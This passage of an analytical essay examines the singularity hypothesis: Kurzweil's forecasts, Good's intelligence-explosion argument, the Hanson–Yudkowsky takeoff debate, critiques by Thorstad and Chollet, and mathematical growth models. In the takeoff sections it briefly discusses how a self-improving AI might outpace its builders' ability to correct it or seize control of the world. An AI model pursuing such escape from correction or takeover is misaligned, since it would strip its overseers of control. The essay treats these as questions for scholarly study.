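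Even a win for Kurzweil would not fully establish that machines had reached human level. He argues that a machine would have to hide many of its abilities to pass the test, since a candidate who instantly solved any mathematics problem would obviously be a computer. He concludes that a machine good enough to pass would be far better than the best people in most fields. Jones and Bergen's results support the first part of this argument, because judges tended to trust candidates who made small typing errors or did not know something. But the results also show that a model can pass by imitating a person's manner. Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". A machine that could not remember what it learned last week might still pass if no judge checked its memory.

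### Intelligence amplification and merging with machines

Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in language and reasoning, to computers in the cloud, which would act as extra layers of neurons. The artificial part of a person's mind would at first have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and millions of times by 2045. According to Mediafax, he told The Guardian that nanobots, robots no larger than about the size of a blood cell, would enter the brain through its capillaries, the smallest blood vessels.

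Kurzweil's emphasis has changed since 2005. That year he wrote that the Singularity would come when technical progress was too fast for unenhanced people to follow, with machines improving their own designs. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he describes the merger of people with AI and writes that "this event is what I mean by the Singularity". In 2005 he expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, but in 2024 he wrote of "maturing nanotechnology" in the 2030s. He kept 2045 as the date of the Singularity, which leaves less time between the two.

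Vernor Vinge thought that intelligence amplification was probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, and that it did not require surgery. He suggested that researchers build better tools for groups to think together, and that chess tournaments admit teams of a person and a computer. He regarded the internet as the fastest-moving project of this kind. He counted any improvement in people's ability to find and share information as a small increase in intelligence, so by his standard intelligence amplification is already part of daily life.

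He was more cautious about connecting computers directly to the brain. He thought a slow link was feasible, and that even 100 bits a second would greatly help people disabled by strokes. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous number of electrodes with extreme precision. Adding new high-speed pathways to an adult brain would be much harder. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the connection.

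So far, brain interfaces have resembled Vinge's slow link. Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. The device had 1,024 electrodes, and the patient, who was paralyzed below the shoulders, used it to move a cursor and play chess on a computer. Other research teams have turned attempted speech into text for people who can no longer talk. These devices restore lost abilities, but nobody has shown that they make healthy people more intelligent. Researchers are also studying tiny robots that could deliver drugs inside the body, but have not used them to link a person's brain to a computer.

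The falling price of computation helps with part of this work, such as interpreting the signals from an implant, but it does not shorten the trials that test whether an implant is safe. The merger therefore depends much more on surgery and medical trials than the 2029 forecast does, and Kurzweil's data on computing are of little use for predicting how fast those will improve.

Even if the connection works, it is unclear how much the human part would contribute. For some years, teams of people and programs played chess better than programs alone, as Vinge had hoped, but programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. The same could happen inside a merged mind. Neurons are so much slower than digital circuits that the artificial part might do almost all the thinking while it waited for the biological part to respond.

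Kurzweil answers that AI will then be an extension of ourselves, not a competitor. This claim is more about identity than ability. Even if the artificial part did nearly all the work, a person might regard it as their own mind, just as they regard both halves of their brain as their own. But if the machine could do that work just as well without the person, the Singularity would not need the merger, though merging would let people take part in it.

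## The argument that self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines designing better machines, unlike Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. In Good's argument, progress speeds up because each generation of machines is better at engineering than the last.

### Good's premises and the ones he left out

Good's 1965 argument is only a few sentences long. It has four steps:

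1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes this condition in its quotation.

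The fourth step does not follow from the other three. Chalmers fills part of the gap. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then a machine that is better at design than people should be able to design something better than itself. But this gives only one improvement. For an explosion, Good also needs three premises he did not state:

- A better designer makes a still better designer, and not just a machine that is better at other things.
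- The improvements do not shrink too fast from one generation to the next.
- Nothing outside the loop, such as the time it takes to build a factory, holds the process back.

Whether self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion depends on the size of the improvements. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, which designs one that is 5% more intelligent, then 2.5%, with the gain halving each time. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If each improvement were 10%, the machines would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first after 49 improvements.

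### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, as he recalls in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as an AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. It might start with very little intelligence and reach the human level after many rounds of rewriting. Good's machine, by contrast, is already far more intelligent than people when the explosion begins.

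Yudkowsky had in mind recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, including its ability to make further improvements. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to separate this from lesser kinds of self-change. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code without getting better at anything. Other programs get better at a task but use a fixed method of improvement, so their gains run out. A program with strong recursive self-improvement also gets better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues found no deployed system that had convincingly done this.

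Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts from a 2008 debate about how quickly AI could improve itself. In one comment, Yudkowsky raised the question of why an optimizing compiler cannot speed itself up without end by compiling its own code again and again. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a computer, and an optimizing compiler looks for instructions that will run quickly. Since the compiler is a program too, it can compile itself. With invented times, the process goes like this:

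1. Programmers write an optimizing compiler and translate it with an ordinary one. The result, version A, takes ten minutes to compile a large program.
2. They use A to compile the optimizing compiler's source code. A finds faster instructions, so the result, version B, does the same job in six minutes.
3. They use B to compile the same source code. B follows the same rules as A and produces the same output, which is another copy of B.

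The time stays at six minutes however often they repeat the last step. B runs faster than A but is no better at finding fast instructions. To make more progress, someone has to invent a new optimization, and a compiler that finishes four minutes sooner doesn't help much with that. A seed AI would avoid this problem only if the gains from one rewrite helped it think of the next.

Yudkowsky thinks that nearly all progress so far has had the compiler's limitation. Natural selection produced eyes and brains, but the resulting animals rarely changed how natural selection worked (sexual reproduction was an exception). People invented writing and science, but they still think with much the same brains as the first farmers. Yudkowsky calls the part that makes the improvements but stays the same a "protected" level. He expects an AI that could rewrite all of its own thinking to behave quite differently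 from anything before it.

By 2017 he considered recursive self-improvement only one of the ways an AI might gain ability quickly. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, had taught itself in three days to play far better than any human, without redesigning itself.

### Chalmers's version of the argument

Chalmers divided the path to superintelligence into three stages. He set cautious time limits, and added the condition "absent defeaters" to each claim:

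| Stage | Definition | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI | At least as intelligent as an average human | It will exist within centuries |
| AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent human | It will follow AI within decades |
| AI++ | At least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse | It will follow AI+ within decades |

He gave two arguments that people can build AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do the same faster. A critic could answer that evolution needed enormous luck.

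The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers argued that the method has to be extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. The usual way of making a human-level intelligence, having a baby, is not extendible, because "better sex" does not lead to more brilliant children. A more accurate brain emulation would not be more intelligent either, although researchers might learn enough from the emulation to find another method. Machine learning is more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Developers built today's leading models this way, and newer models have continued to improve on older ones.

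The step from AI+ to AI++ uses Good's reasoning. Chalmers made one of Good's unstated premises explicit and called it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than any its designer could have made. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach AI++.

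Chalmers also showed that the argument does not need a single scale of intelligence, an idea that critics such as Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject. It needs only a particular ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at building systems with more of that ability. Programming ability could then grow explosively even if "intelligence" had no precise meaning. Other abilities would improve with it only if they were connected to it, which Chalmers thought more plausible for science than for happiness.

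A defeater, in his sense, prevents people or machines from using an ability they have. He gave several examples:

- A disaster, such as a nuclear war, stops technological progress.
- Energy, money or some other resource runs out.
- People decide not to build the next system, or a machine decides that a more intelligent successor is not in its interests.
- Governments, or machines that already exist, prevent others from building one.

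If a machine is unable to design a better one, the proportionality thesis is false, but this inability does not count as a defeater. Chalmers defined defeaters narrowly because otherwise his conclusion would amount to little more than the claim that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it.

He considered choices a more likely obstacle than disasters or shortages. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might ban such research, they agreed that it would not, because a ban would make it more likely that a foreign power succeeded first.

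### One machine against thousands of designers

Good compared his machine with "any man", but it takes thousands of specialists to design a modern computer, using tools that thousands of other people made. A machine could surpass each of them and still be worse at designing computers than all of them together.

The AI researcher François Chollet objected to this argument in a 2017 essay, excerpted in Mind Matters (2018). He argued that no human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself on its own, though billions of people have lived. He expected civilization as a whole to build superhuman AI over a long period. A superhuman AI would then be no more able to build its successor alone than a person is.

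The economist Robin Hanson used a historical example to question the argument. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to develop tools that would help his team develop better tools. His team was years ahead of everyone else, and in 1968 it demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools require "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

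Yudkowsky answered Chollet by pointing out how alike human brains are. People reached the Moon even though the smartest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket. Similarly, he argued, the failures of billions of people are weak evidence of what a machine with a much larger or faster mind could do. He also denied that a large group always beats an individual. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of players who chose their moves together online. AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass what people had learned about Go over many centuries.

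These examples show that one mind can beat many at a game. In Go, the rules never change and a program can play millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner. A chip designer can't practice this way, and designing a chip is much easier to divide among specialists than choosing a chess move.

A better answer to the objection is that a company with one machine as good as a leading engineer can run thousands of copies, if it can afford the computers, so no single machine has to outdo the whole profession. The copies could also exchange results much faster than people can. However, they would tend to miss the same things, whereas a human team benefits from differences in experience.

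The objection therefore does not refute Good's argument, but it raises the level of ability at which the loop can begin. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) already used a higher standard for the outcome, defining an intelligence explosion as leading to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". For the loop to begin, Good's argument similarly requires the machines and their copies to be better designers than the whole community of human designers with its tools.

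### Whether improvements get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this claim extraordinary and thinks its defenders must give correspondingly strong evidence. He argues that the evidence does not support the growth an explosion requires.

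Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first and the rest take longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Similarly, the research needed to double the number of transistors on a computer chip rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that replacing the researchers with machines would not solve this, because the problems themselves get harder.

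Ideas can get harder to find without preventing an intelligence explosion, as long as the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. The 18-fold rise in research was spread over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. The chip industry kept up by hiring more people. If each doubling also made machine researchers 14% more productive, progress would continue at the same pace, and if it made them 30% more productive, progress would speed up.

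Thorstad doubts that they would. He cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

This evidence depends partly on the scale. In the Elo system used for chess, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had noted the general problem that if the argument for an explosion works on one scale of intelligence, it will fail on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one. The argument depends on how much sooner a better machine could design its successor, which neither ratings nor transistor counts measure.

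Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He observed that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad has two good replies. First, Turing is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so his example cannot show that large gains would continue. Second, many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things.

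Yudkowsky argued from evolution. Natural selection applied roughly constant pressure to our ancestors, and successive gains in intelligence did not take exponentially longer to evolve. This is some evidence against sharply diminishing returns, but only up to the human level, and an intelligence explosion would have to continue far beyond that level.

Chollet thought that self-improving systems usually grow linearly or level off. Science, for example, has more researchers and better tools than ever, but he saw no acceleration in its results. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science, but he blamed human bureaucracies and pointed out that the world economy grows exponentially. This is a fair answer to Chollet, but it gives little support to Good's claim of an intelligence explosion, because exponential growth can be slow. As Thorstad notes, a quantity that grows 2% a year takes almost 350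 years to grow a thousandfold.

### What the machines would have to wait for

Some steps in a design process stay slow however intelligent the designer is, and by Amdahl's law those steps limit the speed of the whole process. Thorstad makes the same point about self-improving AI. New chips require mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

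Chollet went further and claimed that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster but still had to use ordinary computers. They would have to run smaller experiments, but Yudkowsky guessed that they might still make progress 50 times as fast.

The guess is optimistic. If researchers kept the same mix of work, a 50-fold speedup would require everything except thinking to take up only about 2% of their time, but training a large model can take months. They could do better by thinking harder about each experiment and running fewer, but nobody knows how much that would help.

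Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers who differed only in how well they chose which ideas to test. When most ideas were useless, a researcher who picked the best idea 90% of the time finished up to 8.9 times as fast as one who did so 10% of the time. But even a researcher who always picked the best idea took about 95 times as long when the tests were slow, like physical experiments, as when they were quick, like computer tests.

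The simulation shows how this kind of bottleneck works but not how serious it is, because Luuk assumed that a more intelligent researcher could not speed up the tests, which real scientists often do. An AI that improved only software would also avoid most of the physical delays, though it would still have to wait for computers to train and test each new version.

The laws of physics limit self-improvement, since no process can run forever on a finite supply of energy and matter. Chalmers accepts this but sees little reason to believe that evolution stopped near the highest possible intelligence. Yudkowsky compares the objection to saying that a supernova is harmless because its temperature is finite. A limit matters to Good's argument only if machines would reach it before becoming far more intelligent than people.

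### Whether a machine can judge its own improvements

A machine that rewrites itself also has to tell good changes from bad ones, or its mistakes will accumulate along with its improvements. Von Neumann noticed a related problem in the 1940s when he studied machines that build other machines. He thought that below some minimum complexity each machine would build a simpler one, while above it the process could become "explosive".

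Zhang and colleagues believe that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, which a system can cross only if it can simulate and evaluate its own workings. They found that current methods do not reach this threshold. When language models repeatedly criticize and revise their own answers, the answers typically stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, the models often make their reasoning worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, still needs human-designed tests to determine which versions to keep.

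The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a stricter solution, the Gödel machine, which changes its code only when it can prove the change is beneficial. But most useful changes are very hard to prove beneficial, and Zhang and colleagues show that no program can correctly decide whether every possible change is an improvement.

That result is less damaging than it sounds, because a machine can improve itself without judging every possible change. It can try a change and keep it if the new version does better. Evolution produced human brains in roughly this way, with no understanding involved.

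Testing works well for easily measured qualities such as chip speed, but Good's argument depends on skill at designing designers, which is much harder to test. To find out whether a new machine has more of this skill, you may have to wait until it has built its own successor and then see how good the successor is at design. A quick test could only approximate this, and a machine could improve at the test without improving at designing designers.

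### Sudden local takeoff or gradual growth

Even if every premise is true, the explosion might happen inside a single project or across the whole economy. Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about which. Hanson asked readers to imagine investing in UberTool, a company that planned to improve a set of tools in secret, using each version to build the next, until it could "take over the world". He thought Engelbart had come closest to trying this, and asked why a small team of AIs should succeed where Engelbart's team had not.

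Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools left the brains of his team unchanged. He expected an AI's progress to be either flat or explosive, because an AI could not improve itself significantly until it passed some threshold, after which each improvement would help produce the next. The first project to cross the threshold might then leave everyone else behind before they could react. Hanson replied that this was a new and untested theory, whereas economists had studied for decades which innovations raise growth rates.

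Hanson listed conditions that would help one competitor pull far ahead of the others, such as success depending on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, or each win making the next one easier. Competitors stay closer together if they copy one another's ideas, share technical standards or need one another's products. Hanson thought information had leaked so easily during the spread of farming and industry that no single group ended up with everything. Yudkowsky agreed with all of Hanson's factors and added several more. He paid most attention to how much the competitors' designs differ, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, and how much each gain helps it make the next. He thought these factors explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

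How fast a takeoff happens is a separate question from where it happens. Luuk quotes Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff as one that lasts "minutes, hours, or days", and Yudkowsky's expectation that a self-improving AI would become superintelligent in "weeks or less". Hanson's alternative was also fast, but many firms and countries would share in the growth. He had estimated from earlier changes in growth that the world economy might come to double about every month, which would make it about 4,000 times as large after a year.

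If the takeoff is sudden and local, the outcome depends almost entirely on the goals of one AI, and its builders may have no chance to correct a mistake. In a gradual takeoff, competitors can catch up and governments have time to respond. Thorstad points out that this difference also affects arguments about human extinction, since it is harder to explain how one AI could seize control of the world if others are nearly as capable.

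### Which premises only measurement can settle

Good was entitled to take two of his steps for granted. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, although building them is also physical work. A machine that surpasses everyone in all such activities is, by definition, a better designer than any one person. The premises that turn this into an explosion are claims about the world:

| Premise | What would help to settle it |
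|---|---|
| The machines design better than the whole human profession | Give both the same long design project and compare the results |
| A better designer makes a still better designer | Compare the successors that weaker and stronger machines design |
| Improvements do not shrink too fast | Record how much research each improvement takes, over several generations |
| Nothing outside the loop holds it back | Record how much of each generation's time goes to training, experiments and manufacturing |
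| The machines can recognize improvements | Check how often changes that they approve turn out to help |

Researchers have to choose how to measure the size of an improvement, and whether self-improvement shows diminishing returns can depend on that choice. The time a machine needs to design a successor is a better measure than a test score because it directly affects how soon the next generation arrives.

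Measurements are also weaker evidence about what happens far outside the range in which researchers made them. Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example would apply equally to a record of five rapid generations of AI. That record would be good evidence about the sixth generation but much weaker evidence about the fiftieth.

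## The mathematics of an intelligence explosion

In his argument, Good does not specify how much each machine improves on the last or how long each improvement takes. If you assume values for these, you can calculate whether progress would slow down, hold steady or speed up without limit, but not whether the assumptions are true.

### One equation and three kinds of growth

Most models of self-improving AI begin with this equation:

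*dA/dt = kA^r*

Here *A* is the AI system's ability, and *dA/dt* is how fast it rises. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines how much progress speeds up as the system improves. When ability doubles, progress becomes about 1.4 times as fast if *r* is 1/2, twice as fast if *r* is 1, and four times as fast if *r* is 2.

The following table shows the results when *k* and the starting ability are both 1:

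| Time | Ability if *r* = 1/2 | Ability if *r* = 1 | Ability if *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |

With *r* = 1/2, ability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With *r* = 1, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. On a graph, the curve steepens toward a vertical line, called an asymptote. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls this "singular growth" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

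*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, but that it may be very far in the future. With the same starting values, the singularity occurs at time 100 for an exponent of 1.01 and at time 1,000 for an exponent of 1.001.

Singular growth has fitted real data before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve with *r* = 2 to two thousand years of world population data. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall that the curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026. One explanation for the fit is that more people had more ideas, which allowed the world to support more people. But Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, notes that population stopped following the curve in about 1970, more than 50 years before the date it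 gave for infinity.

### How research with diminishing returns can still explode

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of research in which ideas get harder to find:

*dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)*

In Jones's model, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The parameter *β* is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Thorstad's fishing pond.

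If the number of researchers stays the same, the exponent of *A* is 1 − *β*. This is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown.

AI could provide researchers much faster than population growth does. Suppose that AI does all the research, and let *A* be its efficiency, meaning how much research labor it gets out of a given amount of computing. The total labor is then *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the amount of computing. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

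*dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)*

If *C* stays fixed, this has the same form as the first equation, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. So *r* is above 1 whenever *λ* is greater than *β*.

For example, suppose *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.5, which are invented values. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent is 0.5 and progress gradually slows. With AI researchers, it is 1.3. Each time efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many researchers, but because some of their work is duplicated, they produce only about 1.74 times as much. The same percentage improvement now takes about 1.41 times as much research. Since 1.74 / 1.41 is about 1.23, the growth rate rises by 23%, and the next doubling takes about 19% less time. If the first doubling took a year, efficiency in the equation would become infinite after about five years and four months. But if *β* were 0.9, each doubling would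 take about 7% longer than the last, and there would be no explosion.

Some writers use *r* for a different quantity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for "returns to research effort", which is *λ* divided by *β*. In the example, their *r* is 1.6 and Ord's is 1.3. Both equal 1 when *λ* equals *β*, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but you cannot compare an estimate of one with an estimate of the other.

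### Why this is an explosion of labor

In this calculation, the AI researchers become more efficient to run, so there are more of them or they work faster, but they don't become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also use some of its research to become more intelligent. Treating it as a lower bound is reasonable if AI can already do every part of the research as well as people can, as these models usually assume.

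Without that assumption, counting researchers can be badly misleading. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that in Jones's model, enough weak researchers can replace any brilliant one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. He separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and shows that an explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

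If research requires every task in fixed proportions and AI can do 90% of the tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the remaining 10%, which makes research up to ten times as fast. After that, more copies of the AI would add nothing. If the AI's capability improves but its efficiency does not, the computers can still run only a fixed number of AI researchers, who have to spread their work over more tasks. Research can then never exceed what the people and that fixed number of AIs could do together.

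In Tadepalli's own model, extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another. This raises the limit on what efficiency alone can achieve, but does not remove it. AI never takes over every task, yet an explosion is still possible if the share left to people shrinks quickly enough. The model includes the computing needed to run AI researchers, but not the computing they need for experiments and for training new systems, so AI could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still stall.

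### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the Dartmouth workshop, published an early model of this loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years when only human computer scientists worked on it. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, he expected it to halve in two years. Cheaper computing would then let the same budget add artificial computer scientists faster, which would make computing cheaper still.

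The model reaches infinity sooner with a larger budget. If a year's spending, at the starting price, buys enough machines to equal the whole human community, it does so in 4.62 years. If the spending buys a tenth as many, it takes 11.11 years, and if it buys a hundredth as many, 21.51 years. Solomonoff thought the middle figure was realistic, but he did not expect anything to become infinite, writing that infinities in science usually mean that the equations break down near that point. He predicted that the community would become at least 100 times as productive in those 11 years, and compared the effect to a century of inventions, from relativity to lasers, arriving in one year.

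In Ord's simpler version, AIs do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs run on these computers, so they now think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years, by which time the computers are infinitely fast.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips:

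| Doublings completed | Months needed with no limit | Months needed if each takes at least one month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 7 | About 47.6 | 48.5 |
| 20 | Just under 48 | 61.5 |
| Infinitely many | 48 | Never |

The first five doublings are unaffected, because the shortest of them takes a month and a half. After that, computers double in speed every month, or about 4,000 times each year, but their speed is always finite.

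The one-month limit makes less practical difference than this suggests. Twenty doublings make computers about a million times as fast. That takes four years without the limit and a little over five with it. People living through either case would probably care much more about the millionfold increase than about whether the curve had a vertical asymptote.

The more doubtful assumption is that each doubling takes the same amount of work. Chip research has needed more and more people and capital. Solomonoff, however, expected a machine with *n* times the processing capacity to do much more than *n* times as much science, because human scientists can share ideas only through slow channels such as speech, while the parts of one large machine would have complete and rapid access to one another. In Jones's equation, *λ* could then be greater than 1. Solomonoff had no such machine to test, so he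 was guessing how much communication holds people back.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec examined the effect of computers gradually taking over from people. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, just as a better algorithm and a better chip design multiply each other's effects. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is a singularity.

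In Moravec's model, computers become 2.72 times as fast in each unit of time when people alone work on them. When people and computers work together, growth looks normal for a long time. In the last five units before the singularity, speed is multiplied by 2.75, 2.81, 2.99 and 3.72, then becomes infinite. Someone measuring the first two increases would find them very hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

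Moravec thought he had been too optimistic about the effect of knowledge, since new ideas often make old ones obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. If computer speed is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential, with no singularity. But if knowledge also increases the number of computers in the same proportion, their total power grows as the square of knowledge, and the model again produces a singularity.

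### Growth that beats every exponential but stays finite

With the equation *dA/dt = kA^r*, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity in a finite time. Other equations allow something in between. Kurzweil gave one in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, where *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

*dW/dt = W + W ln W*

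Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises very slowly as *W* increases. Starting from 1, *W* reaches about 5.6 at time 1, 595 at time 2 and 194 million at time 3, when ordinary exponential growth would have reached only 20. *W* follows the double exponential growth that Kurzweil expected of computing, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date.

Kurzweil justified the logarithm with an argument about networks. If the internet doubles in size, twice as many people benefit, but each person benefits only slightly more. He assumed that each user's benefit is proportional to the logarithm of the number of users. Under this assumption, when a network grows from one million users to two million, its total value becomes about 2.1 times as large.

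This equation never reaches infinity because its doubling times shrink too slowly. For *A* log *A*, the main part of Kurzweil's equation, they shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first million of these fractions total only about 14, but the sum eventually exceeds any number, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. Moravec found in 2003 that squaring the logarithm restores the singularity, because doubling times then shrink roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to less than two.

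Kurzweil preferred the equation with the plain logarithm because he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world with finite matter and energy, and because he thought it matched the trends in computing so far. So although he did the most to popularize the Singularity, he did not expect a mathematical singularity. But his doubt about infinite knowledge is a weak reason for choosing this equation, since double exponential growth would also pass any finite limit fairly soon. An equation with a singularity could describe progress just as well until the limit took effect.

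He had also derived double exponential growth by assuming that spending on computers grows exponentially on its own. Sandberg asked why spending would not grow with knowledge, since a more knowledgeable world is richer. If it did, the equations would again have a singularity.

Ord thinks *A* log *A* is plausible, for example if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the total number grows. However, a little duplicated work, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, would prevent it. If progress were continuous, such growth would be an unlikely middle case.

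### Generation time and the singularity theorem

AI progresses in discrete steps, because people or machines have to build and train an improved system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each step takes the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

With *r* = 2 and a starting ability of 1, ability in the continuous equation reaches infinity at time 1. If ability instead stays fixed during generations of equal length and increases by its own square at the end of each one, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is much faster than any exponential, but ability remains finite after any finite number of generations, however large the gains are, as long as each gain is finite.

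A singularity is possible only if the generations themselves get shorter. Ord's singularity theorem gives two conditions, and both have to hold:

1. Infinitely many generations take a finite total time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps.
2. Ability eventually passes every finite level as the generations continue. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

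The proof has three cases. If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so ability is still finite on that date. If the boundlessness condition fails, ability stays below some limit even after infinitely many generations. If both conditions hold, ability passes every finite level before the date on which the infinite series of generations ends.

Extremely large gains in ability cannot produce a singularity if generations shorten too slowly. Ord gives the example of a system that has no singularity even though its ability *A* is multiplied by 2^*A* each generation, because its generations last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. He contrasts it with a system that does reach a singularity, although its *n*th generation adds only 1/*n* to ability, because its generations shorten slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01.

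But these examples also show that whether a system has a singularity is a poor guide to how dramatic its growth would be. If the system without a singularity starts at 1, its ability reaches a 620-digit number after four generations, at about time 2. The system with a singularity gains only about 14 points in its first million generations, which end at about time 13, and does not reach its singularity until about time 100. The theorem classifies what happens in the infinite limit, so the size of the early gains matters more for anyone asking how much could change in the next few years.

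Generation time also differs from doubling time. If each generation takes a year but the gains keep growing, ability may double in one generation, grow a thousandfold in the next, and grow a billionfold in the one after that. The average doubling time falls toward zero, but each generation still takes a year and there is no singularity.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a continuous model in which improvements affect research only after a delay. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents a singularity, but growth can still be extremely fast. If *λ*/*β* were 2, the number of digits in *A* would eventually double with every delay period.

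### How short a generation could become

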